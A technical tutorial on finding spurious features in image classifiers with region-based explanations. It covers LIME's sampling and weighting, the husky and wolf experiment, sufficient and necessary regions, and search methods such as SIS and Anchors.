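# Using Small Image Regions to Check Whether a Classifier Relies on the Wrong Features

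## The check and what it looks for

An image classifier takes an image and gives a probability to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "husky" and "wolf". Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, which is the share of correct answers it gives on labelled images kept out of the training set. Accuracy doesn't show which part of each image led to the answer. A classifier could label every wolf correctly by relying on the snow around the animal instead of the animal itself, and its accuracy would be the same.

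One way to check which features a classifier relies on is to hide parts of a picture and run the classifier again. Software first divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels that it can show or hide as units. Since the classifier needs a value for every pixel, the software hides a patch by painting over it with replacement values, called the fill, which are often plain grey. If the probability of "wolf" falls sharply when grey covers the snow but barely changes when grey covers the animal, the engineer has reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the snow.

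The result is an explanation of a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use that phrase for text or images that help a person understand how the components of one input relate to the model's answer. They warn that a feature that matters for one input may matter little for others, so an explanation of one wolf picture does not describe the classifier's overall behavior. The engineer compares the highlighted part with the intended content, which is the part and properties of the image that the designers want the decision to rest on, in this case the animal.

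### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

Held-out images normally come from a random split of the same collection as the training images, so any quirk of the collection appears in both sets.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules work on pictures with the original arrangement (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), so testing on more of these pictures cannot show which rule the network uses.

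The same thing happens with real data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", once on the raw posts and once after people had removed many words that would not carry over to other texts. The version trained on raw posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% vs. 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% vs. 69.0%). An engineer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse model. One cause was the header word "Posting". According to the 2016 blog post *LIME*, it appeared in 21.6% of the training posts and almost 20% of the test posts, and in each set only two of those posts belonged to "Christianity".

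Relying on the wrong features matters more in medical imaging. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used each hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

### Who decides that a feature is spurious

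Snow, "Posting" and the metal token are spurious features. Each predicts the label in the collected data but isn't part of what the label means, so it may not predict the label when the classifier is used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two sources of such correlations. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds appear near water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how people gathered the data, such as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. More careful collection can remove the signature, but waterbirds will still appear near water more often.

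A model relies on a feature if its output changes when someone adds, removes or alters that feature and keeps the rest of the image the same. A model may not use a spurious feature even if the feature is present in the data. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measured reliance on backgrounds by comparing accuracy on objects set against backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects set against random backgrounds. With a more recent tool, *RoentMod*, researchers add signs of one disease to chest X-rays that had no findings and record how much the predicted probabilities of other diseases change.

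Researchers have to judge which features count as spurious, because neither the pixels nor the statistics settle it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers rarely use this definition. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found only 12 that did. More often, a correlation was considered spurious because it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or was not something a person would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

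The reasons do not always apply together. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, that shows an angler posing with a freshly caught fish. The label is "tench", the fish's species, so only the fish counts as relevant, but someone describing the photograph would surely mention the angler. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly points out that water behind a bird is a spurious feature if the task is to classify the bird by its body, but the relevant feature if the task is to classify it by habitat.

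Context can also be good evidence. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) compared accuracy on whole images with accuracy on crops around the object. Cropping lowered the accuracy of SigLIP2, a model that matches images to written class names, from 82.1% to 77.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but raised it from 60.9% to 64.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ConvNeXt, a smaller conventional classifier, lost almost no accuracy on the ordinary photographs and rose from 10.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-A. For fungi, cropping lowered the accuracy of a version of ConvNeXt by 2.6 points even after extra training on crops. Janouskova and colleagues attribute this drop partly to cruder crops and partly to the loss of the background, since many species grow only in certain surroundings.

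Whether a highlighted background is a fault depends on what the designers want the model to base the label on and where they mean to use it. It helps if they write both down before anyone looks at a region, because almost any patch of a photograph can seem relevant afterwards. For example, *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, among the documented stand-ins for the disease. A highlighted drain is in the right part of the body and is medically related to the diagnosis, but a classifier that depends on it may miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

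### Sufficient and necessary regions

"The part that matters" can mean two different things. A sufficient region keeps the prediction when a stated fill hides everything else. (Some methods ask for more, namely that the probability stay above a set level.) A necessary region is a part whose removal alone changes the prediction. In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the class that the model ranks first for image $x$, let $x_S$ be the image with only region $S$ visible, and let $x_{-S}$ be the image with only $S$ hidden. Then

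- $S$ is sufficient if $f(x_S) = f(x)$;
- $S$ is necessary if $f(x_{-S}) \neq f(x)$.

A sufficient region is minimal if removing any part of it changes the prediction. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) explains that without this requirement, the region could contain redundant pixels, and the whole image would always qualify.

A photograph of a ladybug illustrates the difference. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) gave it to ResNet50, a widely used classifier, which labeled it "ladybug" with a probability of 0.46. They found a sufficient region, a small set of pixels that still produced "ladybug" when all the others were masked. They also found a region that was both sufficient and necessary. Hiding that region changed the label to "leaf beetle".

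Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. If a second ladybug sat on the same leaf, each insect might be sufficient alone, but neither would be necessary, since hiding one would leave the other in view. Finding one minimal sufficient region therefore doesn't show that the model ignores everything outside it.

When Kelly and Chockler uncovered at most twenty more pixels around the sufficient region in the real photograph, ResNet50 changed its answer from "ladybug" to "eft", a young newt. It answered "ladybug" again when the whole photograph was visible. Showing an image classifier more of an object can therefore make its answer wrong. A region is defined as sufficient only for one particular fill of the masked pixels, so the answer may change when other parts of the image are uncovered. Kelly and Chockler also note a degenerate case in which the fully masked image is already classified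 as "ladybug", so the minimal sufficient region is empty.

### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known demonstration of the check comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people could catch it. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They used Google's pre-trained Inception network to turn each photograph into numerical features, then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that uses a weighted sum, on those features. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

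The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students answered whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions again. The explanations came from LIME, a method that hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the classifier's resulting predictions. For the misclassified husky, LIME highlighted patches of snow.

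Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether a student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is more informative, because most of the students did not trust the classifier even before they saw the explanations. They had just watched it get two out of ten pictures wrong. Nearly half had also guessed that it was relying on snow, but every student was considering other patterns too. After the explanations, almost all of them named snow, and with much more certainty.

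A later news item from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), where Singh went on to teach, describes how a student made the classifier in a few hours and how it seemed to work at first, but does not mention that the flaw was deliberate. The omission matters because an experiment with a planted feature, a spurious feature that researchers put into the training data themselves, is not evidence of how often such flaws arise by accident.

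The flaw was also easy to find because snow separated the training classes perfectly, covers a large area and is easy to name. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, later found explanations ineffective when users did not know the spurious feature beforehand, especially when it was as hard to see as a background blur. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose students with machine-learning training because the task calls for some familiarity with spurious correlations. A radiologist or a product manager might interpret the same grey-and-snow picture quite differently.

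The same people answered the same questions twice about the same ten photographs, so some of the change may come from looking again or from taking the repeated questions as a hint. No group saw uninformative explanations, such as highlights unrelated to the classifier, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from highlighting anything at all. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, call that control critical, and they included it, with separate groups of participants, when they revisited the husky and wolf example.

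In an experiment with written explanations of a model's output, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports 48% accuracy with real explanations, 46% with explanations written for a different case and 45% with none. Confidence was slightly higher with either kind of explanation than without. That effect cannot explain the husky result, where trust went down, and a second look alone seems unlikely to have led 13 more students to settle on snow. But the husky experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of a second look, and with 27 subjects any estimate of the two would be rough anyway.

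### The order of the work

Ribeiro and colleagues knew before the check that their classifier relied on snow, because they had trained it that way on purpose and had seen its predictions depend on snow in 60 further photographs. An engineer with an unfamiliar classifier doesn't have this knowledge and has to start from the image region.

The first step is to compute a small region, either by scoring superpixels or by searching for a minimal sufficient region. The next is to vary the settings before interpreting the result. van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, rebuilt the husky and wolf classifier with 20 training photographs and again found highlighted patches on the snow, but the explanations were volatile and depended heavily on the sampling settings. The division into superpixels and the fill used for hidden parts of the image are also settings to vary.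 If a region disappears when the fill changes from grey to black, it may have been due more to the grey fill than to the classifier.

Only a region that survives these changes is worth comparing with the intended content. If it shows snow where the designers wanted a wolf, the engineer can suspect that the classifier relies on the snow. The last step is to test this by showing the same husky on other backgrounds, such as grass, sand, or a white studio floor. If the classifier answers "husky" on grass but "wolf" on snow, it relies on the snow.

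## Scoring image regions with LIME

LIME, which was used for the husky and wolf pictures, is a feature attribution method. It scores parts of an input by their contribution to a single prediction. For images, the parts are superpixels. LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

### The procedure

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) wrote the steps of the public LIME software as formulas. Let $f(x)$ now be the probability that the classifier gives to one chosen class, say "wolf", for image $x$.

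1. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into $d$ superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui got about 60 per photograph on average.
2. The software makes $n$ copies of the photograph. In each copy it tosses a fair coin for every superpixel and hides the patch on tails. Write $z_{i,j}=1$ if copy $i$ shows patch $j$ and $z_{i,j}=0$ if it hides it. A pixel $u$ in patch $j$ then has the value
$$x_{i,u} = z_{i,j}\,x_u + (1-z_{i,j})\,\bar{x}_u ,$$
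where $\bar{x}_u$ is the fill, by default the mean colour of the patch.
3. The classifier returns a probability $f(x_i)$ for each copy.
4. Each copy gets a sample weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original. If copy $i$ shows $k_i$ of the $d$ patches,
$$\pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad D_i = 1-\sqrt{k_i/d} .$$
$D_i$ is the cosine distance between the copy's list of zeros and ones and a list of all ones, and $\nu$ is the kernel width.
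5. A ridge regression, which is a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, finds the values of $\beta$ that minimise
$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{i,j}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2 .$$
The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the superpixel weight of patch $j$ for "wolf" on this photograph.
6. The software marks the patches with the largest positive weights, usually five.

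The current documentation of the LIME library gives the same defaults that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed: 1,000 copies, a kernel width of 0.25, cosine distance and ridge regression. The ridge penalty $\lambda$ is 1, which Garreau and Mardaoui treat as negligible compared with 1,000 copies. The display function picks five patches, all positive.

The sample weights favor copies that look like the original photograph, but the sampling almost never produces one. With a width of 0.25, a copy that shows 90% of the patches gets a sample weight of 0.98, one that shows half gets 0.50, and one that shows a tenth gets 0.02. Each patch is shown or hidden by a fair coin flip, so nearly every copy shows about half of them. With 60 patches, fewer than one copy in ten million shows 50 or more. The superpixel weights therefore describe how the classifier behaves on half-hidden pictures.

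### Settings that differ between versions

Reporting only that LIME was used doesn't identify the procedure, because its settings vary. In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used Euclidean distance for images and grey as the fill. They used Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to select a limited number of superpixels (ten for their photographs), and then fitted the weights. The library's documentation still describes the kernel as a function of Euclidean distances, but the function that computes an explanation uses cosine distance by default.

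DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the same library, has a default width of 25 instead of 0.25, draws 5,000 samples and returns positive and negative patches together. Cosine distance never exceeds 1 here, so at a width of 25 every copy has a sample weight above 0.999. A copy's closeness to the original image therefore has almost no effect on its weight.

Two functions in the LIME library have a parameter called `num_features`. In the display function, it limits how many patches appear in the picture. In the function that computes the explanation, it limits how many patches the regression may use, and the default of 100,000 is no limit in practice. Setting this second parameter to five to simplify the picture changes the regression and probably the weights.

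### What a superpixel weight measures

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that for a classifier with bounded output, the weights settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their bound on the number of samples needed is too large to be a practical guide. It grows with $d^7$ and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, and at the default width the second factor alone is about $10^{27}$. They acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many patches or the kernel is narrow. In practice, the weights settle with far fewer samples.

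The general formula for the fixed values is complicated, but when the kernel is very wide it simplifies to
$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ shown}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big) ,$$
where the averages are over all ways of showing and hiding patches. Half of those show patch $j$, so the overall average is midway between the average with $j$ shown and the average with $j$ hidden. The weight is therefore the difference between those two averages, which is how much showing the patch raises the probability on average.

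Suppose the husky photograph has one patch of snow, and the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when the snow is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, regardless of the other patches. The average with snow shown is 0.9 and the overall average is 0.55, so the snow's weight is $2(0.9-0.55)=0.7$. For any other patch, such as an ear, the average with the patch shown is also 0.55, because snow is still visible half the time, so its weight is 0. These weights describe exactly how the output depends on the patches, and they are the same for any kernel width, because the output is a linear function of which patches are visible.

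### When two patches work together

The weight LIME gives a region is harder to interpret when the classifier combines features, as real classifiers do. For example, imagine two classifiers that use only a patch of snow and a patch showing the animal's head. The first outputs a "wolf" probability of 1 if either patch is visible, and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 only if both are visible, and 0 otherwise.

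| Visible | "Snow or head is enough" | "Snow and head are both needed" |
|---|---|---|
| Snow and head | 1 | 1 |
| Snow only | 1 | 0 |
| Head only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Average with snow shown | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overall average | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight of snow | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By symmetry, the head also gets 0.5 in both cases. The snow is a sufficient but not necessary region for the first classifier, and a necessary but not sufficient one for the second. An engineer can't tell from two weights of 0.5 whether snow alone would produce "wolf".

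The default kernel does little to separate the cases. With 60 patches at width 0.25, the sample weights tilt the regression slightly towards copies that show more, and the values become roughly 0.49 for "or" and 0.51 for "and". Random sampling moves either number by about 0.016 in a run of 1,000 samples, so the gap is too small to be useful. The quality of the linear fit doesn't help either, because it is the same for both classifiers. The intercept $\beta_0$ differs (0.25 for "or" and −0.25 for "and"), but a real classifier mixes both kinds of behaviour, and the intercept combines them into one number. It is much easier to tell the cases apart by running the classifier twice more, once with only the snow visible and once with only the snow hidden. Methods that search for sufficient regions do this systematically.

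Changing the probability of keeping each superpixel is another way to tell the cases apart. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to networks that predict judgments of image authenticity, uses a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. At 0.7, the two patches would each get a weight of 0.7 if the classifier needs both ("and"), but 0.3 if either is enough ("or"). So if the weights of a group of patches grow when copies show more of the picture, the patches probably depend on one another, and if the weights shrink, the patches are probably substitutes.

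### Features spread over many patches

The "and" case extends to any number of patches. A detector that needs $p$ patches (superpixels) fires in $1/2^p$ of all copies and in $1/2^{p-1}$ of the copies that show a given one of them. The wide-kernel formula therefore gives each of these patches a weight of $1/2^{p-1}$.

Garreau and Mardaoui checked the prediction on a handwritten digit. Their model returned 1 if every pixel of a marked shape was brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. They ran LIME five times with 1,000 samples and black as the fill, and the measured weights agreed with the theory. A superpixel that contained the whole shape got a weight of about 1. If the shape touched two superpixels, each got about a half, even when only a sliver of the shape fell into one of them.

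They say the importance is divided evenly, and find it reassuring that only the relevant patches score. That is true, but the total also shrinks. Five patches get 1/16 each, which adds up to less than a third of the detector's output. A feature therefore looks less important just because it covers more patches.

This can produce a false alarm when an engineer checks whether a classifier relies on the wrong features. Suppose a classifier's "wolf" probability is 0.9 if all eight patches of the animal are visible, plus 0.1 if a watermark in the corner is visible. The probability is 1 on the full photograph, 0.9 with the watermark hidden, and 0.1 with any one patch of the animal hidden. Garreau and Mardaoui show that when a model is a sum of parts, its LIME weights are the sums of the parts' weights. In the wide-kernel limit, the watermark therefore gets 0.1 and each patch of the animal gets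 $0.9/128$, or about 0.007. The watermark's weight is about fourteen times larger, although the classifier depends far more on the animal. The ranking is correct for half-hidden copies, in which the whole animal is almost never visible, but misleading for the full photograph.

Dividing the image more coarsely would reduce this problem, but the choice of superpixels has its own drawbacks. A high weight on a suspicious patch is still a good reason to hide that patch in the otherwise complete photograph and see how the classifier's prediction changes.

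### What the usual picture leaves out

The standard display marks five patches with positive weights but doesn't show how large the weights are. Because the default minimum weight is zero, the fifth patch appears whether its weight is 0.3 or 0.003. A list of the weights next to the picture lets readers see the difference.

LIME's default picture leaves out patches with negative weights. A negative weight means that showing the patch lowers the probability of the class on average. In a classifier with two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so a patch with a weight of −0.3 for "wolf" has a weight of +0.3 for "husky". Suppose the picture for a husky misclassified as a wolf shows five patches of snow. It would look the same whether the animal's face had a strongly negative weight that the snow outweighed or no weight at all. The classifier has learned something about huskies in the first case,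 but may have learned nothing about them in the second.

The library can return the negative patches, alone or with the positive ones. A report should show both in different colours and name the class they refer to. When there are many classes, it also helps to show the weights for the second most probable class, since a patch may lower the probability of "wolf" by raising that of "coyote". The library computes weights for the five most probable classes by default.

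The picture also doesn't show how well the linear model fits. The weights are worth reading only if the weighted sum roughly reproduces the classifier's answers. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* states this condition explicitly for LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the software can estimate the fit and show it to the user. Separately from the picture, the library returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's answers that the linear model accounts for.

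A detector that needs $p$ patches gives a rough reference for interpreting $R^2$. In the wide-kernel limit, its $R^2$ is $p/(2^p-1)$, which is 1 for one patch, 0.67 for two, 0.27 for four and 0.16 for five. The watermark example has an $R^2$ of 0.46. Values in this range are common in practice. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of scanned documents and got an average $R^2$ of 0.39 with quickshift, the library's default segmentation algorithm, and 0.22 with SLIC, another common one.

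However, a higher $R^2$ doesn't always mean a better explanation. When Telnoff and colleagues added finer and finer grids to the text areas of a page, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.29, but the agreement between repeated runs fell from 0.76 to 0.62. I would expect this pattern if the regression had begun to fit noise, because more patches give it more coefficients to adjust.

Computing $R^2$ on a few hundred new copies not used in the fit avoids the problem. A report should give this $R^2$ along with the linear model's prediction for the complete photograph and the classifier's actual output. For the complete photograph, the linear model predicts 1.25 for the "or" classifier above and 0.75 for the "and" classifier, while both classifiers actually output 1.

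### Variation between runs

Because the copies are random, two runs on the same photograph give different weights. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed LIME and its variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and listed this instability among five recurring problems. They note that when an explanation changes, users can't tell whether the method or the classifier caused the change.

How much LIME's explanations vary between runs depends heavily on the settings. The worst figures come from *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), which tested LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the top 20 patches from two runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 (the number of shared patches divided by the number in either list), so about 11 of the 20 were the same. $R^2$ was close to zero.

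Tan and colleagues present this as LIME at its default width of 0.25, but they set the distance to Euclidean, following the 2016 paper. By their formula, a copy that hides half of 20 patches gets a sample weight of about $10^{-70}$, compared with 0.50 under the library's cosine distance. With Euclidean distance, nearly all the copies therefore have almost no effect on the regression, and the ridge penalty shrinks the superpixel weights towards zero, so their order is mostly noise. The diagnosis is convincing for the settings they used, but the figure of 0.4 shouldn't be quoted as the stability of the current defaults.

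Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tested those defaults on InceptionV3, a later version of the network in the husky experiment. They ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed. Agreement between runs, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.889, where 1 means that all runs rank the superpixels identically and 0 means no agreement.

| | Images and superpixels | Distance and width | Agreement between runs |
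|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs, quickshift | Euclidean, 0.25 | About 0.4 (Jaccard, top 20) |
| Lindl and colleagues | Photographs, quickshift | Cosine, 0.25 | 0.889 (Kendall's W, top 10) |
| Telnoff and colleagues | Documents, quickshift | Euclidean, 1 | 0.432 (Spearman, all patches) |
| Telnoff and colleagues | Documents, SLIC | Euclidean, 1 | 0.792 (Spearman, all patches) |

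The last column uses different measures, but Kendall's W can be converted to an average Spearman rank correlation between pairs of runs. With ten runs, a W of 0.889 equals an average correlation of 0.877, which is still well above the results for documents. Part of the gap arises because Lindl and colleagues ranked only the ten patches with the largest average weights, which are the easiest to keep in order, whereas Telnoff and colleagues ranked every patch, including the many with weights near zero. Telnoff and colleagues also used a different distance, a black fill and no ridge penalty, so the documents themselves may not account for much of the difference.

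The comparison is cleaner within the paper's own experiment, where agreement rose with the number of samples, and pages with more patches needed more samples to reach the same level. So 1,000 samples may be plenty for 20 patches but too few for 200. Agreement reached 0.933 when the patches were the text boxes found by character-recognition software.

Lindl and colleagues also found less agreement when a generative model painted a plausible background over the hidden patches (0.852 with a recent model and 0.723 with an older one). Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, reported that generated fills made explanations more robust, but they varied the settings of the method, while Lindl and colleagues varied only the random samples. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because an explanation can be steady under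 one kind of change and not the other.

Explanations can also be stable across runs without being informative. Tan and colleagues propose drawing copies close to the original instead of giving distant copies tiny sample weights, and they report a Jaccard index of 0.998 at width 0.25 with 1,024 samples. By their formula, though, each patch then stays visible with a probability above 0.9999998, so for a photograph with 60 patches, fewer than one run in a hundred would hide any patch. Runs that use only the untouched photograph will agree, but they provide no information about which part of it matters.

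For a single photograph, an engineer can measure the variation directly. The library has separate seeds for the sampling and for the segmentation, and if the user leaves the second one unset, the software picks it at random, so even the patches may change from run to run. Fixing the segmentation seed and repeating the explanation with ten sampling seeds isolates the sampling noise. Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds per explanation on one graphics processor, so ten runs take under a minute. (In 2016, a single explanation of an Inception prediction took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes.)

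The report can then give each patch's average weight, its standard deviation across the runs, and the number of runs in which it ranked in the top five. A snow patch that ranks in the top five in all ten runs is a sound basis for the next step. If it does so in only four, LIME should first be rerun with more samples or fewer patches. The report should also list the segmentation algorithm, the number of patches, the fill, the distance measure, the kernel width and the number of samples.

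## Finding the smallest region that keeps the prediction

Some methods search directly for a small region that is sufficient for the prediction. They can show whether a patch of snow is enough by itself for "wolf", which LIME's weights do not show.

Some methods set a threshold $\tau$ and call a region $S$ sufficient if
$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau,$$
where $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability of class $c$ for image $x$, and $x_S$ is, as before, the image with only $S$ visible. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition. Other methods only require that $c$ remain the most probable class.

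### What "smallest" can mean

Call the pixels or patches that the software shows or hides "units". A sufficient region $S$ can then be small in three senses:

- **One-unit test:** removing any single unit from $S$ takes the probability below $\tau$.
- **Minimal:** no smaller part of $S$ is sufficient, however many units one removes.
- **Fewest units:** no sufficient region anywhere in the image has fewer units than $S$.

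A region can pass the one-unit test without being minimal, because uncovering more of an image can lower the probability, as when the prediction changed from ladybug to newt after a few more pixels became visible. Suppose three patches together give a probability of 0.95, any two of them give 0.50, and one of them alone gives 0.92. At a threshold of 0.9, removing any single patch loses the prediction, so the three patches pass the test even though one of them alone keeps the prediction.

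The one-unit test takes one classifier run per unit in the region. Minimality is much harder to establish because it means ruling out every smaller subset of the region. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a region is both sufficient and minimal is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the fewest units that keep the prediction with a fixed fill is NP-complete for a common type of network. For an image with $n$ units, even guaranteeing a region within a factor of $n^{0.99}$ of the smallest size is NP-hard. With 1,000 pixels that factor is over 900, so the guarantee would barely rule out returning the whole image.

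These are worst-case results, and small problems remain easy. Twenty patches have about a million subsets, which a classifier that handles 1,000 images per second can test in 17 minutes. Testing every subset of 60 patches would take it more than 30 million years. If 20 patches are enough, an engineer can therefore find the true minimum by brute force, but a finer division requires a search that skips most subsets.

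### Backward selection

The method of Carter and colleagues, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), starts from the full image and hides one unit at a time.

1. Hide each visible unit in turn and run the classifier on each result.
2. Permanently hide the unit whose absence leaves the highest probability.
3. Repeat until nothing is visible, and record the order.
4. Uncover the units in reverse order until the probability reaches $\tau$. The visible units are the region.
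5. Exclude that region and search the remainder in the same way, as long as the remainder alone still reaches $\tau$.

Take a photograph of a wolf, divided into four patches, with a threshold of 0.9.

| Visible patches | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Sky, head, body, snow | 0.95 |
| Head, body, snow | 0.95 |
| Head, snow | 0.945 |
| Body, snow | 0.94 |
| Head, body | 0.91 |
| Snow | 0.92 |
| Head | 0.60 |
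| Body | 0.40 |

Suppose that the sky makes no difference in any combination, and that a completely hidden picture gives a probability near zero. The search hides the sky first, because this doesn't change the probability. It hides the body next, because the head and snow together still give 0.945. The snow alone gives 0.92 and the head alone gives 0.60, so the search then hides the head and leaves the snow for last. When the parts are restored in reverse order, the snow comes first and reaches the threshold by itself, so the region is the snow.

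Without the snow, the other three patches still give 0.91, so the search runs again. It hides the sky, then the body, then the head, and restores them in reverse order. The head alone gives only 0.60, but the head and body together give 0.91, so they form another region. Only the sky remains, and the search ends.

The search continues until every unit is hidden, because the probability can drop below the threshold $\tau$ and then rise again as more units are hidden. Carter and colleagues found such dips in practice. Continuing to the end also ensures that every region passes the one-unit test. At each step the search hides the unit whose removal leaves the probability highest, so if hiding that unit takes the probability below $\tau$, hiding any other unit would too. Hiding all the regions together takes the probability below $\tau$, so their union is a necessary region at that threshold.

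The search does not guarantee that a region it returns is minimal or has the fewest units. If head and body had given 0.948 instead of 0.91, the search would have hidden the snow before the body, because 0.948 is more than 0.945. It would then have returned head and body first, although the snow alone still gives 0.92. A difference of 0.003 between two combinations that both keep the prediction would have changed the order, so an engineer should look at all the regions, not only the first.

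With $p$ units, one search takes $p(p+1)/2$ classifier runs. That is 10 for four patches and 1,830 for 60, but about 4 billion for the 89,401 pixels of a typical ImageNet picture. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, by Carter, Jain and colleagues, therefore introduces a faster version that uses gradients. In a single pass, a gradient estimates for every pixel how much the probability would change if that pixel faded into the fill. The software hides the 100 pixels whose removal should matter least, recomputes the gradient and repeats, about 900 times per image. Finding one region for each of 32 images took Carter and colleagues one to two minutes on ten graphics processors.

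The gradient version still runs the classifier on the final region, so that region is sufficient. But it uncovers pixels in blocks of 100, and the last block may contain pixels that the classifier doesn't need, so the region may fail the one-unit test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also avoids testing pixels one by one. It adjusts a soft mask to be as small as possible while keeping the chosen output nearly the same. A soft mask has values between "shown" and "hidden", so an engineer has to round it and run the classifier again before calling the result a sufficient region.

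Details of the search can affect where the regions lie. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images, Carter and colleagues noticed that one network's most important pixels clustered along the bottom edge. They suspected that the software was breaking ties between pixels in a fixed order. When they added tiny random noise to break the ties, the pixels clustered near the centre instead. For another network, the gradient version selected pixels near the edges more often than the original search did, although both returned valid regions. A pattern in the location of regions is worth interpreting only if it also appears with random tie-breaking and with a different search.

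### Anchors

A region that is enough to keep the prediction when the rest of the image is grey may not be enough when something else surrounds it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) requires the prediction to hold while the rest of the image varies. Let $z$ be a random variant of the photograph $x$, and let $\hat{c}(z)$ be the most probable class for $z$. A set of superpixels $A$ is an anchor if
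$$\Pr\big[\hat{c}(z)=\hat{c}(x) \mid z \text{ keeps } A\big] \geq 0.95 .$$
The probability on the left is the anchor's precision. Ribeiro and colleagues made the variants by superimposing another image on everything outside $A$. An anchors library from the software company Seldon can also fill superpixels with their average values, according to its documentation.

The search for an anchor starts with an empty set, forms candidates by adding one superpixel, and estimates each candidate's precision from random variants. A sampling rule assigns most classifier runs to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. The search then adds another superpixel to each of the ten best candidates and repeats the process. Among the candidates that meet the requirement, the software returns the one with the largest coverage, which is the probability that a random variant contains the whole anchor. Adding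 superpixels can only reduce coverage, so the software tends to return short anchors.

With the settings that Ribeiro and colleagues chose, the anchor the search returns has a precision of at least 0.95 with a probability of at least 95%. It may not be the smallest such anchor, because the search may have dropped a smaller one. Their explanations took a few seconds to a few minutes to generate.

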